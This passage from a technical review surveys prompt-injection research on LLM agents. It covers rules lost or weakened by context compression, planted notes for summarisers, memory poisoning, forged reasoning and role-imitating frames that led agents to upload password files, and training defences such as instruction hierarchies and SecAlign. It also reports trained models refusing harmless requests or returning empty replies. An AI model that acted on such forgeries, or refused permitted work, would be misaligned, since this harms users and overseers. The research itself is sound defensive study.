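In the attacks described so far, compression *promotes* text, so that the attacker's request keeps its meaning but appears to come from a more trusted source. Compression can also *distort* text, changing its meaning but not its apparent source. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) classifies the 2025 work CompressionAttack as a study of this kind of shift in meaning.

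Distortion matters most when it happens to a rule. Suppose that the user of the cooking app says early on that no recipe may contain nuts because of an allergy. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three ways in which such a rule can fail:

- **Eviction**: the rule is missing from the new context.
- **Semantic weakening**: the rule survives in a looser form, such as "prefers recipes without nuts".
- **Misbinding**: the wording survives but applies to the wrong thing, for example only to Saturday's guests.

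A provenance label would help detect text that had been promoted to a more trusted source, but not a user's rule that had been weakened. The summary would still correctly attribute the rule to the user, even though the user's original version was stricter.

### When compression drops a genuine rule

Santos-Grueiro tested whether rules reach the model when space runs short. He calculated the available space by subtracting fixed material, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions, and room for the reply from the model's advertised limit. He then compared that space with the amount of text competing for it. When everything fitted, all the methods he tested kept the rules. Plain truncation and rolling summaries each lost rules in 7 of 10 cases at moderate overflow and in all 10 at severe overflow. The agents' original configurations lost them in 3 of 10 cases at moderate overflow and 4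 of 10 at severe overflow.

He also replayed recorded conversations from two agent frameworks under artificial pressure. Rules in a protected place, such as the system prompt, always survived. Rules stored as ordinary conversation disappeared, came out weaker, or survived only because the harness exceeded its limit. The recorded conversations would not have overflowed without that pressure, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

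Chen measured what agents do next. In each test, an agent received a rule, did some routine work, and then got a request that the rule forbade. Some rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit of $100. Others were safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a private key. While the rule was in the context, none of the seven models ever broke it. The table gives the share of 27 runs per model that broke the rule in other conditions, in per cent:

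| Model | Rule never given | After compression | After compression, with injected text asking for the rule's omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 59 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 59 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 41 | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 30 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 22 |
| All | 47 | 30 | 28 |

Chen calls this *governance decay*. On the five models that an AI judge checked, agents never broke a rule that survived in the summary, but broke 38% of those that did not. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of company policies when working from its own summaries and 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

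After compression, violations of company policies rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of safety norms rose by 6. The effect also depended on where the rule was placed. A rule in the system message was unaffected because the harness did not compress that message. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was a user's standing instruction, and by 45 when it was a memory entry.

Santos-Grueiro, by contrast, found no unsafe action in 90 trials. The two results are compatible, because a missing rule does harm only if something pushes the agent towards the forbidden act. In Chen's tests, the user asked for that act directly, and most of the requests would have been reasonable without the rule. Chen also set a tight limit of 15 words. When he raised it to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

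An attacker can try to get a rule deleted by planting a note for the summariser. Chen's standard note made no difference on average, as the last two columns show, but notes tailored to each model were more effective. In a test on company policies, a long hostile document without a note led to violations in 40% of runs on both GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding a note posing as a system instruction raised the rate to 85% on GLM but lowered it to 20% on Claude. A note about saving space raised Claude's rate to 65%.

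Chen proposes keeping rules outside the compression and reinserting them word for word afterwards. This brought violations back to zero in the main tests. But a forged operator notice in the recent conversation, purporting to replace the rules, still led to violations in 17% of runs. Stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced the rate only to 10%.

A longer summary is more likely to keep details the user gave, such as an allergy, but also more likely to keep an attacker's link or account number. Fei and colleagues note that instructing a model to summarize faithfully also means instructing it to remember what strangers wrote.

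### Why one injection can last

An injection in a web page normally works only while the page is in the context. Once a summary includes the injected text, the injection can keep working even if the attacker takes the page down. By then, the harness has discarded the tool message that showed where the text came from.

Further compression doesn't remove a planted claim from the summary either. Dabirsiaghi compressed conversations five times in a row, and in all 54 series the planted claim was either present in every round or absent in every round. By contrast, violations of genuine rules rose from zero to 78% over four rounds in Chen's experiments. The two studies used different prompts and word limits, so this doesn't prove that summarisers preserve forged instructions better than real ones. Still, a defender can't count on an injection fading as the conversation goes on.

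Long-term memory keeps the text after the conversation ends, as with the instructions Varonis planted in Copilot. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) call this sleeper memory poisoning in *Hidden in Memory*.

In a later session, the attacker's words may no longer look like an injection. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a memory writer can record outside text as a past preference or a confirmed procedure. A filter for suspicious phrases would miss the forged notice once the summariser has rewritten it as a plain sentence about what the user likes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) likewise lists an agent's own summaries as one way untrusted text gains authority.

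Developers can keep memories in Bedrock for up to 365 days. The default prompt gives the summariser its earlier summaries along with the new conversation, so a planted instruction might be copied into a new summary before the old one expires. Unit 42 did not test this.

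## How does a model decide who is speaking?

Even if a harness labels every message correctly, the model may still treat a web page's words as the user's. Ye and colleagues call this error *role confusion*. This is puzzling because a model could always find the true role from the last real special token that opened a message, yet forgeries without any real special tokens fooled almost every model that Edelman and colleagues tested.

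### A rule that two layers can follow

To show how a model could find the role from real markers alone, Edelman and colleagues designed a small transformer. A transformer processes a sequence in layers, and in each layer every token can take in information from earlier tokens. The first layer of this design records, at each token, whether the token just before it was a start marker. The second layer looks for the latest role name that follows a marker. Slightly simplified, it gives the token at position *j* the score

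κ*j* + β(*n_j* + *r_j* + η*f_j*)

Here *n_j* is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", *r_j* is 1 if the token follows a real start marker, and *f_j* is 1 if it follows a fake one. Each is 0 otherwise. The term κ*j* gives later tokens a higher score, and β is large enough that a late position can't make up for a missing marker. The token with the highest score supplies the role.

The number η sets how much a fake marker counts. If η is 0, a role name gets 2β after a real marker and β after a fake one, so the forgery fails. If η is 1, both role names get 2β, and the later one, which is the attacker's, wins.

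In a conversation without fake markers, *f_j* is always 0, so η has no effect on the output. Training on ordinary conversations therefore can't move η towards its safe value. The same small network can also classify a message without using the role names, based on how much more often users write its words than tools do. This works on most ordinary conversations too, because a short request usually comes from a user and a block of data from a tool. A transformer can easily represent the correct rule, but ordinary training data doesn't favour it over the others.

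### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues built *role probes* to find out which cues a model uses. A role probe is a simple classifier that estimates which role a model assigns to each token, based on the model's activations (the numbers it computes for that token at each layer).

Ordinary conversations make poor training data for such a classifier because user messages both carry the user label and are written in a user's style, so the classifier could learn either cue. The researchers instead took 250 passages of non-chat text from the web and other sources and put each one under the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool labels, which gave about 1,250 sequences for each model. Since the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only how a label changes the model's activations on the text that follows it. The researchers excluded the label's own tokens and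 added random filler to keep the passages at matching positions.

For a token *t* with activations *h_t*, the probe gives each role *r* the probability

P(*r* | *h_t*) = exp(*w_r* · *h_t* + *b_r*) / Σ_s exp(*w_s* · *h_t* + *b_s*)

where training sets the weights *w* and *b*, and the sum runs over all the roles. *Userness* is P(user | *h_t*), the probability the probe gives to the user role. Systemness and Toolness are the same measure for the system and tool roles, and CoTness (from "chain of thought") is the measure for the model's private reasoning.

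The researchers used a probe only if it could identify both the labels on unseen neutral passages and the roles in real, correctly labelled conversations. Its training data contained no such conversations.

### Style against the label

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes, including the private reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. When Ye and colleagues removed all the labels, the average was 83%. When they put the whole conversation under a single user label, the reasoning still had 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

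They then tested four models on 200 real conversations, with answers that each model had written itself. In one condition the users' words had the correct label, and in the other the whole conversation was under a tool label, as if it had come from a web page. If the label decided the role, Userness would fall to almost nothing in the second condition. The table gives the averages for the users' words:

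| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Toolness, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Replacing the user label with a tool label lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points. Text in the assistant's style was even less affected and kept 85% to 98% of its probability on the assistant role under a tool label. The results were similar at all depths of the models, so later layers didn't correct the mistake.

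Ye and colleagues conclude that a label and a matching style activate the same internal feature, and that style activates it more strongly. But style was less dominant in a more realistic test, in which they ran 100 attacks on an agent using commands hidden in web pages. The commands had an average Userness of 51% and Toolness of 33%.

### Forged reasoning

Reasoning models are trained to rely on the conclusions of their own private reasoning. An attacker who can make outside text pass for that reasoning gains more trust than one who poses as the user. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding a forged passage that imitated the style of the target model's reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was allowed.

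One experiment tested forged reasoning with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. The requests alone, or with standard jailbreaks, succeeded at most 4% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the average to about 60%, ranging from 17% on the most resistant GPT-5 model to more than 80% on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini. The attack also succeeded between 74% and 92% of the time on three models from other companies. Forged arguments that had nothing to do with safety, such as what the user was wearing, worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models did not assess the passage as a claim from a stranger.

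In the most informative test, another model rewrote each forged passage in normal prose, changing only the style and keeping the argument. The attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the passages' average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, lower than the original forgeries. Across 626 attempts with original and rewritten passages, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest.

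Smaller edits had smaller effects. The paper gives a starting success rate of 61% for gpt-oss-20b. Turning the clipped sentences into standard ones cut that rate to 26%, replacing a single common two-word phrase cut it to 42%, and changing the pronouns cut it only to 58%. The order of these effects is more reliable than the exact rates, because the paper reports a success rate of more than 80% for the same model in its main test.

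In a plain-language account from June 2026, Ye and colleagues say that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, but still don't track where it came from. If so, the defence also gives a model less reason to act on its own conclusions, because it makes the model distrust text that reads like reasoning.

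### A thousand attacks on an agent

Users have no uniform style that a rewrite could remove, so Ye and colleagues instead varied the text around an injected command. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a Wikipedia page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords and keys. The researchers put the same command in 212 different frames. Some frames identified the speaker in plain words, others imitated the chat templates of other models, and 30 gave no sign of a role.

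The frames changed the Userness of the command itself. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all frames and all of the top 5% by Userness. The researchers then ran 1,000 attacks with randomly chosen frames and pages. The agent tried to upload the file in 2% of attacks in the lowest-Userness group and 70% in the highest.

Part of this effect could come from the frames themselves, since naming the user may persuade the model in some other way. To check, the researchers fitted a regression that controlled for the named role. Among frames naming the same role, a Userness score ten points higher went with about 1.8 times the odds of success. This doesn't prove that Userness causes the model to obey, because frames for the same role still differ in wording and layout. For example, one of the frames with the lowest Userness presented the command as a value inside a tool call,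 and a model might ignore such a command even if it had no notion of roles.

### Distance from the start

System messages almost always come first, so a model could learn to treat early text as system text regardless of its label. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b. They removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a system message, with its real label, at the hundredth token. The message's Systemness was about 5%, no higher than that of the unlabelled text just before it, while unlabelled text at the very beginning had close to 100%. When the system message came first, Systemness still fell quickly as the text went on.

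This may help explain why long system prompts lose their authority. In a related test, the researchers gave the model 160 pairs of conflicting system and user instructions. The ratio of Systemness to Userness scored 0.74 at predicting which instruction the model would follow, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token count alone scored 0.59.

If the effect carries over to real attacks, presenting the notice on the lemon tart page as a message from the operator would help the attacker little, because the notice comes too late in the sequence to resemble system text. The model could still mistake it for the user's words. But Ye and colleagues ran this test on only one model, and they warn that companies train models to handle system prompts in very different ways.

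### The "Who Said What" test

Role probes need access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for commercial models, so Edelman and colleagues questioned the models instead. In their "Who Said What" test, they put a finished conversation in the context, pick a few words that occur in it only once, and ask the model whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They then compare the probabilities the model gives "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer.

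One version of the test has misleading content. The researchers merged several consecutive messages from a real conversation with an agent into one message, without separators, and asked about a passage in the middle that originally had a different role. A model that judges a passage's role by its wording will answer wrongly.

The other version uses random web text for every message, so the wording can't be used to identify the speaker. It also puts fake special tokens and role names around part of one message, so a model that treats anything resembling a marker as real will answer wrongly.

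Fake structure caused Gemini 3.6 Flash to make mistakes, but misleading content almost never did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. Qwen3.5-27B answered wrongly every time in both versions.

These comparisons are rough. The researchers found that the answers depended on how they worded the question, and they caution against reading too much into the apparent trade-off between the two weaknesses. They also tried several styles of fake marker on each model and reported the most effective one, so the models look more dependent on structure than they would have with a single style.

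### How a model could end up with one cue or the other

Edelman and colleagues studied where these habits come from by training tiny transformers on an artificial language in which users and tools tend to use different words. The training imitated a real model's, starting with mostly unmarked text, then moving to conversations with real special tokens, and finally to conversations in which some messages used the wrong role's words but the assistant still responded correctly.

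Before the last stage, the models judged who was speaking by the words of a message. They resisted fake structure, but misleading content fooled them. The last stage reversed this. The models' attention moved from the words to the nearest role name, whether the marker before it was real or fake. Forgeries that combined misleading content with fake structure worked both before and after.

A similar experiment on Qwen3.5-27B gave similar results. After training against misleading content, the model correctly answered every question that contained it, but still failed every time when fake markers imitated Qwen's own format. With other fake formats, it was right 36% of the time. After training against fake markers, it recognised all of them, including formats it had not seen in training, but still got every question with misleading content wrong.

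### Does style dominate?

Two accounts of how models decide who is speaking are closer than their wording suggests. Ye and colleagues hold that style overrides the true label, while Edelman and colleagues find that models mix content and structure in different proportions. In a footnote, Ye and colleagues define "style" as any cue an attacker controls, including position and plain statements about who is speaking. Their 212 frames support this wider reading, since the ones with the highest Userness imitate the markers of a chat template, which count as structure in Edelman and colleagues' terms.

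The true label also has some effect. To pass their first check, the probes had to tell the roles apart on neutral text by the label alone. When forged reasoning with a user label lost its style, its average Userness rose from 3% to 63%. Zhan and colleagues likewise found that the same characters were much more effective as real special tokens on three of four models. The label seems to matter most when nothing else in the text contradicts it.

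The accounts differ on whether the model uses one internal feature or several. If style, fake markers and real labels all act on the same feature, a model that learns to resist one false cue by relying more on the real label should also resist the others. The training of Qwen3.5-27B carried over very little, which suggests a model can learn about each cue separately. This evidence isn't decisive, because the training concerned a question about sources and may have changed the model's answers more than how it represents roles.

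For now, the mixed account fits more of the results. Style clearly outweighs the label in the four open-weight models that Ye and colleagues probed, but misleading content hardly affected Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a defender can't assume that a new model has the same weakness as the last one.

### Position, role and label

Instructions can also conflict without an attacker, and these conflicts show how much the message role matters. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separate three things that usually go together: where an instruction comes in the sequence, which message role it has, and how the text labels its source. They gave 14 open-weight models short tasks with up to five incompatible instructions. In one task, instructions from the operator, a project's configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different way to capitalise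 data field names, and Qwen3-8B followed the one in the tool result.

When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the first one won between 72% and 95% of the time, counting replies that followed either. In separate messages its share fell to between 23% and 63%. The model families also differed in how they treated an instruction from the operator:

| Model family | Later instruction wins, among user, tool and memory messages | Operator's instruction, placed first, beats a later one |
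|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

Qwen 3 mostly follows whichever instruction comes last, which helps an injection because tool output usually comes after the system prompt and the user's request. When the gpt-oss models act, they mostly follow the operator, as OpenAI trained them to. But they often took no action, and across all replies gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's instruction 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%.

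Laddha and colleagues also compared a genuine system message with the same text in a user message, where only the wording attributed it to the operator. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the genuine system message won less often on every model, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The gap could mean that wording matters more than role, but it could also arise because the chat templates put the tool descriptions next to the system message, so the instruction was farther from them when it was in a user message. The disadvantage disappeared in formatting tasks, which offered no such tools.

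The genuine developer role still made a difference late in the sequence, which complicates the finding about distance from the start. When the operator's instruction came last, the gpt-oss models followed it 88% of the time with the genuine role and 54% to 63% with only a written label. In the probe experiment, however, a late system message on gpt-oss-20b hardly registered as system text. The developer role may behave differently from the system role in these models, or the probe experiment's shuffled, unlabelled conversations may have been too unusual to generalize from. Low Systemness does not necessarily mean that an operator's instruction has lost its effect.

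Language can also be a cue. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, found that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was only 3 percentage points, but it was relatively large in models that followed the hierarchy poorly. A change of language presumably makes it easier to tell where one speaker stops and another starts.

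### What a linear probe can show

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this difference in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose, with one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's. The models followed the system message in anywhere from 10% to 96% of cases.

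Llama-3.1-8B followed it only 10% of the time. Even so, a linear probe on the model's activations just before it began to answer could predict which side of the conflict would win, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 0.97. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the wording style reached 0.80, so the activations contained much more information than those two features.

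Balp-Straffon and colleagues then compared three ways of building such a probe. All three separated the two outcomes well, but their directions were quite different. To test which directions affected behaviour, they added them to the activations while the model was writing. On a set of four conflicts, the model normally followed the system message 13% of the time. Adding the direction with the best separation raised this to only 16%. Adding the average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53%, although this average had almost no effect in two of the eight test conditions. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction affects behaviour.

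Unlike role probes, these probes predict which instruction the model will follow. They could do this by detecting that the model's output will be JSON, even if the model doesn't represent who asked for it.

The same caution applies to the results of Ye and colleagues. A Userness of 85% is the probe's confidence, and the probe was trained on neutral passages that look nothing like a conversation. Style might shift the activations in the direction the probe reads without changing whatever the model uses to distinguish roles. The link between Userness and successful attacks makes this less likely, but the researchers never changed the activations directly to see whether the model's obedience changed too. Edelman and colleagues found that probes trained this way were inconsistent as detectors. They got better results by training on whole artificial conversations, as a later section describes.

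The method doesn't suit every model either. Ye and colleagues note that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text along a straight line, but fewer did so for private reasoning. gpt-oss-20b had the best separation across all roles, and the results on agent attacks and on distance from the start also come from that model.

The four models in their main comparison have between 20 and 120 billion parameters (weights), and Balp-Straffon and colleagues probed models with 7 to 20 billion. Size might matter, because in Google's Gemma 4 family the smallest model gave no extra priority to an instruction for being in the system message, while the 31-billion-parameter model gave it a lot. Larger commercial models still obey forged user messages, but nobody outside the companies can check whether the internal cause is the same.

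### Could a model recognise the role and still disobey the ranking?

When a model follows a command on a web page, it either misclassifies the page's text as the user's or classifies it correctly and follows the command anyway. The output is the same in both cases. Ye and colleagues argue for the first explanation because probes show that the model's internal representation of injected text resembles that of the role the text imitates, even before the model generates any output.

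Edelman and colleagues provide the best support for this from another method. They asked two open models who had sent a passage that had just fooled them, and both models attributed it to someone other than the tool every time. The models made no such mistakes on harmless conversations. However, when the attacker added an instruction to say that everything came from a tool, one model gave the correct source for almost every forgery and still carried out the attacker's task. A model's answer about a source can therefore differ from whatever determines its actions, which also limits what the "Who Said What" test can establish.

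Llama-3.1-8B seems to fit the second explanation. It followed the system instruction almost every time when nothing contradicted it. When the user's instruction conflicted with it, the model followed the system instruction less often than when both instructions were in a single user message. Separating the roles evidently shifted its behaviour in favour of the user, as if it distinguished the two roles but ranked them in the wrong order. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call such models "anti-hierarchy".

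Laddha and colleagues' results suggest a simpler cause. In the models they tested, the first of two instructions lost much of its advantage when the two were in separate messages, whatever the roles. The same may have happened with Llama, which they did not test. If so, its behaviour is weak evidence of whether it recognises the system role.

Both kinds of failure probably occur. Userness predicted much of the variation in whether agent attacks succeeded, but 30% of attacks failed even in the group where it was highest. Systemness and Userness together predicted the outcomes of ordinary conflicts only moderately well. A model can also refuse a request from someone it has correctly identified, as Claude Opus 5 did with most of the AgentDojo attack tasks when the real user asked for them.

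The right fix depends on which of these failures occurs. Training a model to rank its sources more strictly would help if it recognises a web page as a web page but obeys it anyway. If it mistakes the page for the user, the same training could make things worse, because the model would follow the supposed user more faithfully. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the model's internal representation of the role without changing the text, then see whether the model still obeys, which none of these studies has done.

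## Does training a model to rank its sources solve the problem?

AI companies already train their models to follow the instruction hierarchy, and this makes many prompt injections fail. It's less clear what the models learn. A model can pass the tests either by working out which role a text came from or by recognizing what attacks usually look like, and the second skill helps little against a new kind of forgery.

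### Conflicting instructions in different roles

Training a model to rank its sources goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI. They compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, because the models often gave text from strangers the same priority as text from the developer. They built training conversations that put different instructions in different roles, then trained a model to give the response that the ranking requires.

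Some lower-ranked instructions are compatible with higher-ranked ones, as when a user asks a car-sales assistant to speak Spanish. To teach the model to follow these, the researchers split requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts in different roles. The correct response fulfilled the whole request. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, the correct response was usually what the model would have written without the lower-ranked instruction.

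The researchers treated every instruction in a web page as a conflict. They taught a second model to write injections into search results through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the well-scored ones more likely. One of its requests was to include a link to a certain website in the answer, the same request as in the notice on the lemon tart page. The first model then learned to answer as if the injection weren't there.

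Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had the same training without the hierarchy examples. Training on the hierarchy improved resistance on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on attacks left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. In one example, a user message contained a bracketed "system note" announcing an exception to the rules, followed by a request for a secret password. The comparison model revealed the password, while the hierarchy-trained model refused. Only describing the hierarchy in a system message worked much less well than training.

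The trained model also more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues thought powerful attacks would probably still succeed, and saw the blanket rule for web pages as something to refine later. OpenAI's current exception for README files refines that rule but makes the correct response harder to define.

### OpenAI's training in 2026

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a rule about sets of responses. Let *B*₀ contain every possible response, and let *C_i* contain the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting down from system to developer, user and tool. Then

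*B_i* = *B_{i−1}* ∩ *C_i* if the two sets have any response in common, and *B_i* = *B_{i−1}* otherwise.

Each role can further restrict what the roles above it allow, but can't overrule them. If the developer allows only "yes" or "no" and the user asks for a poem, the model should ignore the user's request. The rule works only if the model knows which role each instruction really came from, and a forger tries to disguise that.

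A training task has an instruction in a higher role, such as a ban on a certain word, and an empty slot for a message in a lower role. An attacking model without safety training drafts a message for the slot, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the result. The model being trained then writes several responses to the final message, and a short Python program rewards those that obey the higher-role instruction. The attacks get harder as training goes on because the attacking model tests them on a model that is improving.

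The tasks are deliberately simple. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that a model may fail a complicated task for reasons unrelated to the hierarchy, and that an AI judge can score subtle conflicts wrongly. Models also find shortcuts, such as refusing everything. To discourage this, the researchers included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the higher-priority message says is not confidential. When they left these tasks out, the model's helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

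Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the individual scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own prompt-injection test | 44 | 100 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections in tool output | 88 | 91 |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84 | 95 |
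| Conflicts between developer and user | 83 | 95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86 | 86 |
| Chat answers preferred over those of OpenAI's older model o1 | 71 | 66 |

OpenAI's injection test uses a fixed collection of attacks that try to make an agent send malicious emails or do similar damage. The perfect score means GPT-5-Mini-R resisted every attack in that collection. The training appears to have made the model's ordinary answers slightly worse (last row).

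Another test used attacks that insert a fake system message to give the attacker authority. GPT-5-Mini-R resisted these better than the original model. The researchers had kept this attack out of the training, but the attacking model could try any strategy during training and may have tried something similar.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious than those near the bottom. According to the paper, earlier published training methods stopped at three or four levels.

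### Teaching a model to prefer the right answer

Related research uses only two categories, trusted instructions and untrusted data. In *StruQ* (2024), the software puts the two in separate parts of a "structured query", and training teaches the model to follow only instructions in the trusted part. If *x* is an input with an injection and *y_w* is the correct answer to the real instruction, training minimises −log *p*(*y_w* | *x*), which makes the correct answer more probable.

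StruQ held up well against attacks written by people. But *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that a computer-optimised attack succeeded more than half the time. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which uses examples of good answers but not bad ones. Making a good answer more likely does little to rule out a bad one, because a language model has so many possible answers.

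SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. Suppose that the instruction asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data consists of the word "omelette" and a question about the history of yoga. The preferred answer *y_w* is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer *y_l* is about yoga. Training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(*y_w* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_w* | *x*)] − β log [π(*y_l* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_l* | *x*)] )

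where π is the probability that the model under training gives an answer and π_ref is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was originally and the rejected one less likely.

With this training, handwritten attacks never succeeded in the tests, and optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. One of the optimisers, GCG, uses the model's weights to search for a string of apparent nonsense that makes an injection work. It takes over half an hour per example. Few real attackers have access to the weights, so this was a demanding test.

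Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied the method to the larger Llama-3.3-70B and found that the model stopped doing much of its work as an agent. In one case, a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and it returned an empty message.

SecAlign's training examples always had the injection at the end of the data. The model had learned to ignore the last instruction it received, and in an agent's first step that instruction is the user's request. The researchers moved about half the injections to the beginning of the data. The table compares the original model with two trained versions, in per cent:

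| | Original model | Injections only at the end | Injections at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8 | 15.5 | 84.5 |
| AgentDojo attack success rate | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent attack success rate | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Web-browsing tasks completed, no attack | 62.2 | 48.6 | 59.5 |

The model version with the best security scores resisted every AgentDojo attack, but it also failed to do most of what its users asked. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of ordinary tasks the model completes.

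The second change was to have the original model write both the preferred and the rejected answers. InjecAgent attacks then succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 28.5% when GPT-5 wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues think training a model on another model's answers partly teaches it to copy their style. Their method also improved the balance between security and usefulness on four other models, including Qwen3.6-27B.

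Training a model to rank its sources relies on the harness giving every piece of text the correct role. If a harness puts a stranger's words in a trusted message, as OpenClaw's event queue did, this training can't correct the mistake. It may even make the mistake more harmful, because a trained model gives more influence to whatever has a privileged label, as He and colleagues point out. They add that ordinary training conversations have the same effect, because the assistants in them almost always obey the system message.

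### Recognising a role or recognising an attack

Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could resist a command on a web page to send someone a file of passwords. In *role perception*, the model identifies the page as tool output and gives it no authority, however the command is worded. In *attack memorisation*, the model has learned from training that requests for password files are often attacks. Memorisation may fail when an attacker asks for something that looks innocent.

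The usual tests can't show whether a model recognises roles or reacts to suspicious phrases. The attacks appear only in lower-ranked roles, in both training and testing, so either kind of model scores equally well.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model responds to a suspicious sentence's role or its wording by moving the sentence into a trusted role. The researchers trained a GPT-3.5 model on data built using Wallace and colleagues' method. In each test, a system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user made such a request. The researchers added a sentence telling the model to ignore that instruction, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message.

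The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. After training, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so the difference between the roles had almost disappeared.

A system message that sets a rule and then cancels it is ambiguous, so refusing isn't clearly wrong. The test also covered only 50 cases in ten fields, and it used an old model and a reconstruction of OpenAI's data. Still, a model that had got better at recognising roles should have distinguished the two versions more, not less. Fisher's refund tests fit this explanation, since a calm note worked more often than an explicit order. Ye and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which found that models detect injections through shallow cues such as matching words.

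### The shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless but ambiguous examples to find out what a model learns when it has no attacks to memorise. In one example, the system message contains an instruction to classify a text as a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is a question about what would happen if humans lived forever. The correct response is to classify the question rather than answer it.

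They then tested the model on real attacks collected from two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust, in which players try to extract secrets or force the reply "Access Granted". The scores improved greatly, but some easy attacks still worked. When a user asked the model to check the grammar of "Access Granted", it printed those words, although its system message allowed that reply only for someone with the right password. The training data had included tasks similar to grammar checking as system instructions.

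The researchers therefore swapped the contents of the system and user messages. A model that tracked roles would then have followed the other instruction. The tested model gave largely the same responses, so it had apparently learned to perform certain kinds of task regardless of which message contained them. Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected much of this behavior.

The improved model relied on a second shortcut. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system message. In one simple password test, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the main instruction lowered performance less.

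The sentences changed both the wording of the system message and the position of the main instruction. To isolate position, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens in one test, and in another they added no text and changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. In both tests, the farther the instruction was from the beginning, the less the model treated it as a system instruction. The model had learned to obey whatever came first. Similarly, Ye and colleagues' probe on gpt-oss-20b gave text at the very beginning a high Systemness even without a label.

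### A gap in the position numbers

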